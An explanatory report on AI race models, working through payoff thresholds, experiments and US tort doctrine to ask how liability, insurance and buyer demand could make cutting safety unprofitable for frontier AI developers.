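# Liability, Insurance and Buyer Demand in the AI Race

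## What AI race models assume about payoffs

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build advanced artificial intelligence, in which whoever arrives first gains a large advantage. Economists and AI safety researchers study it with race models, which are simplified games where developers choose how much safety to give up to be first. Developers cut safety by skipping or shortening precautions, such as tests before release, to deploy sooner. In these models, each developer can have reason to cut safety even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

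Some AI company leaders see their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

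The strength of the temptation depends on payoffs. A payoff is the money a firm expects to end up with, given its own choice and its rivals' choices. Much of it comes from the prize, the value of winning the race or of holding a lead for a time. Customers and investors help set the prize, and courts and insurers help set what a firm loses after an accident, so both can change. Most race models leave these groups out and fix the payoffs in advance.

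### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much of the later work on AI races cites or extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

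If a team wins the race without a disaster, it receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0, whoever caused it. The variable e, called enmity, ranges from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). For a company, e can measure how much worse second place is than first, even without hostility.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, and that all have chosen the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Now one team shaves a small amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the team gains ε × es/µ. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now more likely to fail by ε. That costs ε/n. While the gain exceeds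 the cost the team keeps shaving, and so does everybody else. They stop where the two are equal:

s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least en, the teams keep full safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both kept full safety, but its expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/4. With five such teams, safety falls to one fifth. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, neither team cuts safety.

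The risk of disaster can rise when every team knows every other team's capability. The front-runner then wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. For the two teams above, the average chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a related tendency in human players, who chose unsafe moves more often when they had fallen behind. In the experiment, unsafe moves gave a higher immediate payoff and sped a player up, but raised that player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying the race.

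### The figures that go in at the start

Translating the model's abstract units into money shows which sums matter. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a firm, a rival's win leaves it with $40 billion, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. Then e is the difference between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the difference between winning and disaster, which is 60/100, or 0.6. Two firms with µ = 1 will choose a safety level of about 0.83, and the chance of disaster is about one in six. If a rival's win leaves the firm with nothing, the chance is one in two. Doubling every dollar figure doesn't change these results, because the potential gains and losses grow in proportion.

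Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found the same pattern in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. Insofar as the pledge shrinks the winner's and losers' payoffs in the same proportion, it doesn't change safety. It makes firms more careful only by narrowing the relative gap between those payoffs.

Policy designers can look at three quantities that race models usually hold fixed. One is the prize. Customers set most of it by choosing the leading product and staying with it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) attribute the advantage of an early release partly to user data, which improves the product, and partly to the difficulty of switching once an AI system has learned a user's habits. Investors set the rest when they value a company for being ahead. In October 2026, Anthropic told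 prospective shareholders that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may then advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The prize may well be the most powerful of the three. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race, and would take 69 under a common rule that sets the best pace for them as a group. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between these two cases if full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk, and 69 percent if it carries a 25 percent risk. These shares fall to 65 and 44 percent, respectively,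 when Gan averages over the order in which the causes of racing are removed. The figures are illustrative, since the prize and most of the other inputs are assumptions.

Another fixed quantity is the firm's private loss from a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team that causes a disaster ends up exactly as badly off as a rival that took every precaution. Bova and colleagues note that this assumption fits a disaster that hits all firms equally, such as one that leads governments to ban the technology. It does not fit an accident for which one company has to pay.

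Newer models keep the assumption in another form. In Gan's scenario, a catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake, and losses to the rest of the world do not count. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster likewise ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. They add in a footnote that firms bearing some of the losses to society would find it easier to hold back and would race in fewer circumstances. In practice, legislatures and courts decide how much of those losses a firm must bear, insurers decide how much to cover and at what price, and the firm's assets limit what anyone can collect. Choi and colleagues are among the few to treat liability as an amount that policy can set.

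The revenue from an unsafe product is also fixed in these models. A winner whose system happens to work receives the full payoff of 1 however many precautions it skipped, as if buyers did not notice or care. Real buyers can refuse the product, pay less for it or demand a contract that makes the seller cover their losses.

A promise to behave well can leave all three quantities unchanged. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan expects the audits to lower risk somewhat by increasing safety effort. In Gan's model, the audits do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

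### Three ordinary incentives for safety

Companies that sell cars, food or aircraft also compete on speed and price, and most of them do not abandon safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, attribute this to incentives from markets, liability and regulation.

Markets reward safety when buyers can recognise it. People who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy another, and a company that sells dangerous products loses its reputation. But this mainly protects customers, and some harm falls on people who are neither the firm that caused it nor its customers, which is called an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen cars for a brake fault. A failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers, who could not have protected themselves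 by refusing to buy the car. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds that the company's prospectus describes AI's harms as possible costs to its shareholders and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else.

Tort liability, a court-enforced duty to pay people one has wrongfully injured, closes part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a patient who can sue after a surgeon amputates the wrong leg. Courts usually award damages to compensate the victim for the loss, and in exceptional cases they may add punitive damages to punish the injurer.

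Under a negligence rule, an injurer owes money only for failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is negligent. The cyclist must normally show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

Strict liability applies whether or not the injurer took reasonable care. If a defect in a new toaster starts a kitchen fire, the family can recover damages from the shop or the manufacturer without proving that either was careless. Courts defend the rule partly by arguing that a business can often bear or insure such a loss more easily than the person it injures.

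Insurance moves a loss to someone else for a price. A motorist pays an annual premium, and after a crash the insurer pays the injured party, up to the policy limit. This makes victims more likely to receive their money, but the insurer pays instead of the careless driver, so the effect on how carefully people drive depends on whether careless drivers pay higher premiums.

Regulation, the remaining incentive, can act before anyone is hurt, by forbidding a practice or by fining a company that skips a required test.

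### Why the incentives may be weaker in AI

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which profit greatly from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety, each lowering its standards because the others do. They argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together shifted much of the cost of failures onto firms in established industries. These firms still race, but the lowest profitable standard is one that regulators and buyers can accept.

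They offer this as an explanation and do not test it. They also allow that trying for a clear lead may not be the best strategy in such industries, or that some unidentified factor may hold firms back. A company also cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so the comparison cannot show how much liability and customers would achieve without that requirement. It does suggest that if AI companies cut safety, part of the reason may be that other people pay for the failures.

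Buyers know little about how safe an AI system is, and developers may not know much more. Engineers cannot fully explain the decisions of neural networks, so a company can sincerely underestimate a risk. The threat of damages will not deter it from a failure it does not foresee.

The harms also fall on people other than the buyers, including people not yet born, who cannot penalise anyone. Courts buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but the defendants suffer if the software is biased. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that a victim could hardly identify one company to sue. Others may be too large for any company or insurer to cover, and a firm that can lose no more than it owns has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

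AI was lightly regulated when Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, and they expected regulation to remain difficult because officials need detailed technical knowledge, companies can move abroad, and AI systems can act faster than officials can respond.

Their most serious doubt is that courts and markets may fail to restrain a company that makes a sudden leap and gets years ahead. Such a company could profit by undermining competitors or seizing resources, with little need to please customers. Courts could hold it liable for an accident only if the accident is not catastrophic, the law has kept up, and someone can still enforce a judgment against it. In that case, they argue, safety measures imposed before release may work better than payments after the harm. They treat such a leap as a hypothesis, but note that very rapid progress without one could also move too fast for the courts.

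They assume firms care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case because employees and founders often care about avoiding harm for its own sake. They also assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, which makes racing worthwhile, though they concede that later entrants do better in many markets. If that is true of AI, a smaller cost would be enough to keep firms careful.

In their account, liability lowers the payoff from cutting safety whether or not the rival also cuts it. Later models add penalties and a chance of detection, which makes it possible to ask how large the cost must be in each case. The success of a proposal to make unsafe deployment expensive therefore depends on whether courts, insurers, customers and investors can together impose an expected cost greater than what the firm gains by cutting safety, even when it believes its rivals will cut theirs. The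 expected cost is the probability of a loss multiplied by what the firm would actually pay.

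## How large a cost would make cutting safety unprofitable

Suppose two firms race for a prize of $100 billion and the loser gets nothing. If both keep safety, or both cut it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A firm that cuts safety while its rival keeps it has a 70 percent chance. A firm that wins after cutting safety bears an expected cost of C billion dollars, which it would have avoided by keeping safety.

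A firm's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by what it would keep if it won. In billions of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps safety** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| **Firm cuts safety** | 0.7 × (100 − C) | 0.5 × (100 − C) |

If C is zero, a firm expects more from cutting safety whatever its rival does ($70 billion against $50 billion if the rival keeps safety, and $50 billion against $30 billion if the rival cuts it). A cost of $10 billion makes both firms poorer but doesn't change their choice, because cutting is still worth more in each case ($63 billion against $50 billion, and $45 billion against $30 billion). Both firms therefore cut safety and expect $45 billion each, when they could have had $50 billion each by keeping it.

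### The lower and upper thresholds

If the rival keeps safety, the firm does better to keep it too when 0.7 × (100 − C) is less than 50, so the lower threshold for C is $28.6 billion. If the rival cuts safety, the firm does better to keep it only when 0.5 × (100 − C) is less than 30, so the upper threshold is $40 billion.

The cost needed to make cutting safety unprofitable is higher when the rival also cuts, because only the winner bears it. Cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning by 20 percentage points whether or not its rival cuts, and that increase is worth $20 billion. A firm that cuts alone wins 70 percent of the time, so a cost of $28.6 billion reduces its expected profit by $20 billion. If both firms cut, each wins only half the time, so the cost has to be $40 billion to have the same effect.

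Between the thresholds, the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. At a cost of $35 billion, if the rival keeps safety, cutting it yields $45.5 billion and keeping it yields $50 billion. If the rival cuts safety, cutting yields $32.5 billion and keeping yields $30 billion. Both firms keeping safety and both cutting it are therefore stable outcomes, because neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

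A firm in this position needs some confidence in its rival. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival keeping safety. Keeping safety then yields 30 + 20q, and cutting it yields (100 − C) × (0.5 + 0.2q). Keeping safety pays when

q > 100/C − 2.5

At a cost of $30 billion, cutting safety is unprofitable only if a firm is at least 83 percent sure that its rival won't cut safety. The required confidence falls to 50 percent at $33.3 billion and 36 percent at $35 billion. A proposal that can impose a cost between the thresholds, but no higher, therefore also needs some way for firms to see what precautions their rivals take.

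### Other leads and other prizes

Write V for the prize and let a firm that cuts safety alone win with probability 0.5 + g, where g measures the lead it gains. The same two comparisons give:

lower threshold = V × g / (0.5 + g)

upper threshold = V × 2g

Both thresholds rise and fall in proportion to the prize. For a $10 billion prize and the same lead, they are about $2.9 billion and $4 billion. The lead matters as much as the prize:

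| Chance that a lone cutter wins | Thresholds for a $100bn prize | Thresholds for a $10bn prize |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $9.1bn and $10bn | $0.9bn and $1bn |
| 60% | $16.7bn and $20bn | $1.7bn and $2bn |
| 70% | $28.6bn and $40bn | $2.9bn and $4bn |
| 80% | $37.5bn and $60bn | $3.8bn and $6bn |
| 100% | $50bn and $100bn | $5bn and $10bn |

If cutting safety guarantees victory over a careful rival, the upper threshold equals the whole prize. If it gives only a slight edge, a cost of a tenth of the prize is enough to make cutting unprofitable, and the upper and lower thresholds are nearly equal. Faster safety tests reduce the edge by shortening the delay that precautions cause, so they can have the same effect as heavier penalties.

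The thresholds are also lower if the loser keeps a valuable business. If that business is worth $40 billion, the firms are competing only for the $60 billion difference between winning and losing, and the thresholds fall to $17.1 billion and $24 billion.

### What makes up the cost

C is a sum of three terms:

C = expected damages + extra insurance premiums + lost sales

Suppose cutting safety adds 5 percentage points to the risk of an accident. For damages alone to reach the lower threshold, the firm would have to face a payable bill of about $570 billion, since 5 percent of that is about $28.6 billion. Reaching the upper threshold would take a bill of $800 billion. If the added risk were 1 percentage point, reaching even the lower threshold would take $2.9 trillion.

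If the firm owns nothing but the $100 billion prize, it could not pay such a bill. A 5 percent risk of losing everything is an expected loss of $5 billion, about a sixth of the lower threshold. The firm could not pay with a smaller prize either. If the prize were $10 billion, the bill would have to be about $57 billion to make cutting safety unprofitable, which is still 5.7 times the prize.

Premiums and lost sales cost a firm money whether or not an accident happens. If skipping tests raised a firm's premiums by $3 billion, on top of $5 billion of expected damages, it would still have to lose $20.6 billion in sales, about a fifth of the prize, for cutting safety to become unprofitable. The $3 billion is invented, but the premium would have to be far larger to change this result much.

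An insurer that charges careful and careless firms the same premium reduces C, because it pays damages that the careless firm would otherwise have paid.

### What the example simplifies

The example charges C only to the winner. That suits damages, since a firm whose product reaches few users is unlikely to injure many people, but higher premiums and wary customers can hurt the loser as well. If every firm that cuts safety pays C whether it wins or not, cutting alone yields 70 − C, compared with 50 for keeping safety, and cutting alongside the rival yields 50 − C, compared with 30. In both cases, cutting becomes unprofitable once C exceeds $20 billion. No value of C above or below that threshold produces two stable outcomes, and a firm's best choice no longer depends on what it expects its rival to do. A charge for releasing a system without precautions can therefore deter cutting at a lower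 level than a charge that only winners pay.

The example also assumes that the firm cannot pass C on to its customers through higher prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to competing firms and bargains with each over the fee. Making the provider liable for accidents has much the same result as leaving the cost with the firms that use the model. The paper covers errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice and excludes catastrophes. Still, a developer that can raise its fees will bear less than the full C, so a policy would have to impose a higher cost to reach the same threshold.

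The effects of other simplifications are harder to estimate. The model has only two firms, which are equally able and both know g and C. Each firm makes a single all-or-nothing choice, whereas real firms decide how much safety to cut and revise that decision as the race goes on. The thresholds are the costs at which a firm changes its decision, and the harm its product does to the public could be much larger or smaller.

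### Races in which others may find out

A firm that cuts safety may also lose sales because others find out. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes that possibility in a model of a race lasting W rounds. The first of two teams to finish wins a large prize, and both earn smaller sums from their products along the way. A team that cuts safety moves s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions. But it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and in each round others may discover that it is cutting safety, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

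Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when players tend to copy whoever earns more. If the race is short, so that the prize dwarfs the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on the setback risk and the speed advantage:

- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), keeping safety spreads.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), cutting safety spreads, although the teams would earn more if all of them kept it.
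- If p is below 1 − 1/s, cutting safety spreads and also earns the teams the most.

For a team that moves 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. A careless team would have to expect to lose everything in more than 78 percent of its wins before carefulness prevailed. This is partly because, in this model, a team that cuts safety always beats one that keeps it. The $100 billion example gives a similar answer with g = 0.5. If the rival is equally likely to cut safety or keep it, the cost would have to exceed two thirds of the prize. The model's figure is higher because it counts earnings per round, which favours a team that finishes sooner.

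Discovery hardly matters in the short race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives payoffs for the same model, with a prize worth 100 per round and product sales worth 4. With those payoffs, raising the chance of discovery in each round from zero to 100 percent lowers the setback risk needed to make cutting safety unprofitable only from 77.5 to 76 percent. The change is small because a team found to be careless loses its sales during the race but can still collect the prize.

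In a race of a million rounds, the prize is negligible compared with sales. The setback risk needed to make cutting safety unprofitable is then 64 percent if nobody ever finds out, and 40 percent if there is a one-in-four chance of discovery in each round. At even odds of discovery, cutting safety is unprofitable even with no setback risk. Buyers' influence therefore depends on whether AI developers earn their money gradually or in one decisive win. If they earn it in one decisive win, buyers would have to be able to refuse the winning product as well as earlier ones.

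Han and colleagues warn that rules against cutting safety can do harm where the setback risk is low, because the teams earn less than they could without the rules. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out injuries to people outside the race.

### Penalties that take time and penalties that take money

A second paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models a race in which careful teams can punish a rival that cut safety in the previous round. They might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. The punishment slows both the rival and the punisher.

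A punishment that stops the rival removes the middle range of setback risk in which teams cut safety against their common interest, even if it also stops the punisher. Careful teams that punish then have the advantage whenever the risk exceeds 33 percent. A punishment that halves the rival's speed lowers this threshold only to about 67 percent, from 78 percent without punishment. Cutting safety still does not die out, because careful teams that never punish do just as well as those that do, and careless teams can return once the non-punishers are common.

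Han and colleagues find that strong punishment can work even when it harms the punisher as much as the offender. When the risk of a setback is low, however, it suppresses risk-taking that would have been worthwhile. Rewards, in which one careful team helps another move faster, avoid this problem but help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. They therefore favour rewards while the risk is unknown and strong sanctions once it is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

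The results barely change when careless teams also risk being caught and losing a round's income, because speed decides a short race. A penalty's effect may therefore depend on whether it slows a team down. Damages awarded years later take money but leave the team's lead intact, whereas a court order that halts a release, or a customer that insists on tests before buying, delays the team.

These results assume that every team competes with every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulate other networks. A regular grid, in which every firm has four neighbours, changes the results very little. When a few firms compete with many others and most compete with few, cutting safety becomes less common across almost all combinations of speed and risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms. But the few frontier AI developers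 all compete with one another, which looks more like the fully connected case, so the finding gives little reason to expect that a smaller cost would make cutting safety unprofitable for them.

### People racing for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people respond to the size of the private cost. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In each round, a player chose between a safe move, which advanced the company one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced it 1.5 steps.

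Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When a safe player faced an unsafe one, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

A winning or tied player who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe moves. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

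The researchers derive thresholds much as in the $100 billion example. Two players who always choose safe moves expect 59 points each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 points before accounting for the setback risk, and the rival gets 5.4. Two players who are always unsafe expect 68 each before the risk. The lower and upper thresholds are therefore maximum risks of 51.5 and 92.1 percent. The 60 and 90 percent groups both lay between them, where all-safe and all-unsafe play are both stable if players can only do one or the other throughout. However, a player in the 60 percent group had to be about 68 percent sure that the rival would play safe for safe play to have the higher expected score, while a player in the 90 percent group had to be only about 3 percent sure.

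From the second round on, participants chose unsafe moves 64.0 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. The planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent groups showed no difference. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose unsafe moves significantly more often than the others, by about eight percentage points. A separate test of each participant's willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

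Raising the private cost well above the lower threshold thus changed behaviour only modestly. One reason may be that a small amount of cutting can be enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single unsafe move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback, but against a rival who is always safe, it wins the whole prize instead of half. When strategies can react to the rival, always playing safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the stable strategy is to start safely and then copy the rival's last move. A penalty proportional to how much safety a firm cuts has the same weakness, because a small cut incurs only a small penalty and can decide a close race.

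Players' odds of choosing an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just made one. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis done after the planned comparisons had failed, and it does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. The sums at stake were also small, and the players were individuals without shareholders or lawyers. Who makes the decision may matter as well. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts frontier language models through the same race and finds that they adopt extreme policies, while people vary more.

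### What liability removes and what it leaves

The setback in the experiment fell on one player. A far worse disaster may not slow the race if it would ruin every firm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals deciding when to deploy a very powerful AI system. If the system failed, each would suffer the same loss D, whichever of them had deployed it. D therefore cancels out when a firm compares deploying with waiting, so a larger disaster does not make either firm more willing to wait.

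In an invented example, deployment costs $10 billion and has a 95 percent chance of success, the winner takes everything, and a failure would cost each of the two firms $200 billion. A racing firm deploys as soon as the technology is worth $10.5 billion. If the two firms decided together, counting both their losses, they would wait until it was worth $31.6 billion.

A liability that only the deploying firm pays does not cancel out. With a liability of $100 billion, the firm waits until the technology is worth $15.8 billion. With $400 billion, twice the cost of the catastrophe (2D), it waits until the technology is worth $31.6 billion, as the firms would if they decided together. Tan calls this the double liability rule and concedes that no firm or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums still delay deployment.

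Tan proposes that a firm post the money before deployment and forfeit it if it releases a system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. The $400 billion figure, however, assumes that the firm pays only if the system fails. If forfeiture is certain, the sum can be far smaller, because a certain loss of $20 billion has the same expected cost as a 5 percent chance of losing $400 billion.

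Liability of this kind doesn't change the prize for coming first, so a firm that expects to lose everything by coming second may reasonably give up its deposit and deploy anyway. Tan therefore combines liability with sharing the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser a third of the prize would delay deployment as much as the $400 billion liability would.

Gan's model of three racing labs puts a size on each source of pressure. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule for all three labs, 0.25 points would be enough. The 8.3 points have three parts:

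- **Discounting** accounts for 0.25 points. Labs prefer money sooner, at 3 percent a year.
- **The hazard externality** accounts for 0.50 points. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
- **The contest** accounts for 7.5 points. Each month of lead improves a lab's chance of winning the prize at its rivals' expense.

Liability acts on the hazard externality by making a lab pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. This externality accounts for only 0.50 of the 8.3 points, but a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard also gives too much weight to every gain from speed, including its gain from the contest. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, the 8.3 points would fall to 2.75 even with the contest still running, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest alone would reduce that probability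 to 12 percent, and a common rule would reduce it to 6 percent.

The ranking of remedies changes if the danger is lower. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, making each lab count its own hazard in full reduces the risk to about 8 percent, while removing the contest reduces it to about 10 percent. Liability therefore compares better with the other remedies in less dangerous races.

Full liability could make a lab weigh the hazard even more heavily, because the lab would also have to pay for losses to everyone else, which Gan leaves out. To accept delay on the same terms as a common rule, a racing lab would have to weigh the hazard from its research 33 times as heavily as it does now. Losses to the public might well be that large, but liability would have this effect only if the lab could pay for them.

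The 7.5 points for the contest are the least certain of these figures. The model assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and it attributes to the contest whatever part of that choice discounting and the externality don't explain. Still, in the model, reducing the prize from half to a quarter of what the labs together stand to gain lowers their research share from 50 to about 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Customers and investors can shrink the prize in this way, but damages for an accident do not.

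## Which liability rules reach an AI developer

Damages reduce a developer's gain from cutting safety only if someone can win them. If an AI system does $10 billion of harm and the victims have a 10 percent chance of winning in court, the developer's expected bill is $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it no more than a certain $1 billion bill would. Settlements change this little, because a firm that will probably win at trial has no reason to offer a large sum beforehand.

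In the $100 billion race, damages alone reached the lower threshold only if the firm owed about $570 billion. If only one claim in ten succeeds, the accident would have to cause $5.7 trillion of harm to have the same effect.

The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to get through several steps to win, and the chance of winning is the product of the chances at each step. A plaintiff might have a 40 percent chance of proving that the developer was careless, then a 50 percent chance of proving that this caused the injury, then a 50 percent chance of defeating the developer's defences. The overall chance of winning would be 10 percent. Legal rules matter to the race because they remove some of these steps and make others easier.

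### What a plaintiff has to prove

**Duty** is usually the easiest step, because people generally owe care to anyone their conduct foreseeably endangers. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted in May 2025 that releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk and that the defendants were in a position to control it.

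**Breach** is harder to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American negligence law reaches only developers who skip well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. Suppose a developer does the usual safety training and testing, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. The developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

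What counts as well established depends partly on what other developers do. Courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, though they can find a whole industry careless. In 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying radio receivers, even though most of its competitors did not carry them either. Still, if every firm in a race shortens its tests, courts may hold each of them to a lower standard. A firm's expected liability for cutting safety would then drop when its rivals cut safety too, which is when that liability needs to be highest.

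In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must prove a **defect** in the product instead of a breach of duty. Under American law, a product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, designed dangerously or sold without adequate warnings. AI cases mostly concern design and warnings, since all users of a model get the same product. In many states, the plaintiff in a design case must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. That comes close to proving negligence, even though lawyers call product liability strict.

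**Causation** requires a negligence plaintiff to show that the missing precaution would, more likely than not, have prevented the injury. Suppose a developer skipped a test that would have prevented 40 percent of the injuries its model caused. No individual victim can show that the test would probably have prevented their own injury, so the developer may owe nothing. If the test would have prevented 60 percent, the developer may owe damages for every injury, including those the test would not have prevented.

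The injury must also be a foreseeable result of what the developer did. This requirement is hard to apply to AI systems, which can fail in ways nobody expected. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers asking courts to adopt a broader idea of foreseeability in AI cases.

**Damage** must be of a kind that courts compensate. They compensate bodily injury and property damage far more readily than purely financial loss, so a shop that loses a week's sales because a cyberattack stopped its supplier often recovers nothing. Weil concedes that nobody can bring a tort suit over election interference or the spread of misinformation.

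### How a developer can defend itself

A developer may defend itself by blaming the user. In most American states, a court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, and misuse that the developer could not have foreseen can defeat the claim altogether.

A developer may also argue that a criminal caused the harm. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, but generally not if the crime was one of the risks that made the developer's conduct careless. An AI company that has published warnings that its model is useful for cyberattacks will find it hard to call such an attack unforeseeable.

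Terms of service can cap what a customer may claim or send the dispute to private arbitration, but they do not bind people who never agreed to them, including most victims of an externality.

In the United States, a developer can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge in Garcia's case wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a final ruling against speech protection would deter the development of generative AI if other courts followed it. Another federal statute, Section 230, shields websites from liability for what their users post, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers text that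 a model generates.

Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### What each rule does to care and to deployment

A liability rule can affect both how carefully a firm builds a system and how widely it deploys it. Suppose a developer could sell a system in three markets, with profits of $100 million, $60 million and $30 million before the cost of precautions. In each market, the system would cause $80 million in expected harm to outsiders. Reasonable precautions cost $10 million per market and cut that harm to $40 million. Assume for now that courts make no mistakes and that every victim with a valid claim recovers in full.

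| Rule | Precautions taken | Markets entered | Firm's profit | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 3 | $190m | $240m |
| Negligence | Yes | 3 | $160m | $120m |
| Strict liability | Yes | 2 | $60m | $80m |

Under negligence, the firm takes precautions because they cost $10 million, less than the $80 million it would otherwise owe in damages. It then owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it enters the third market, where it makes $20 million and other people lose $40 million. Under strict liability it would have to pay that $40 million, so it stays out.

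Weil explains the difference with a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other road users or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. By the same logic, a court hearing a negligence claim is unlikely to ask whether a company should have released a poorly understood AI system at all.

Product liability can work like negligence or like strict liability. Where the plaintiff must show that a safer alternative design existed, a firm that used the best available design owes nothing for the remaining harm, as under negligence. Some states also let a plaintiff win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, so a firm can be liable even if no better design was available.

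For a firm deciding whether to cut safety, though, the comparison is closer. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and has a 1 percent chance of happening if the firm keeps its safety measures and a 6 percent chance if it cuts them. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay $100 million with the measures and $600 million without them, a difference of $500 million. Under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, it expects to pay nothing with them and $600 million without them. Negligence therefore penalises cutting safety more heavily, provided that victims can prove carelessness.

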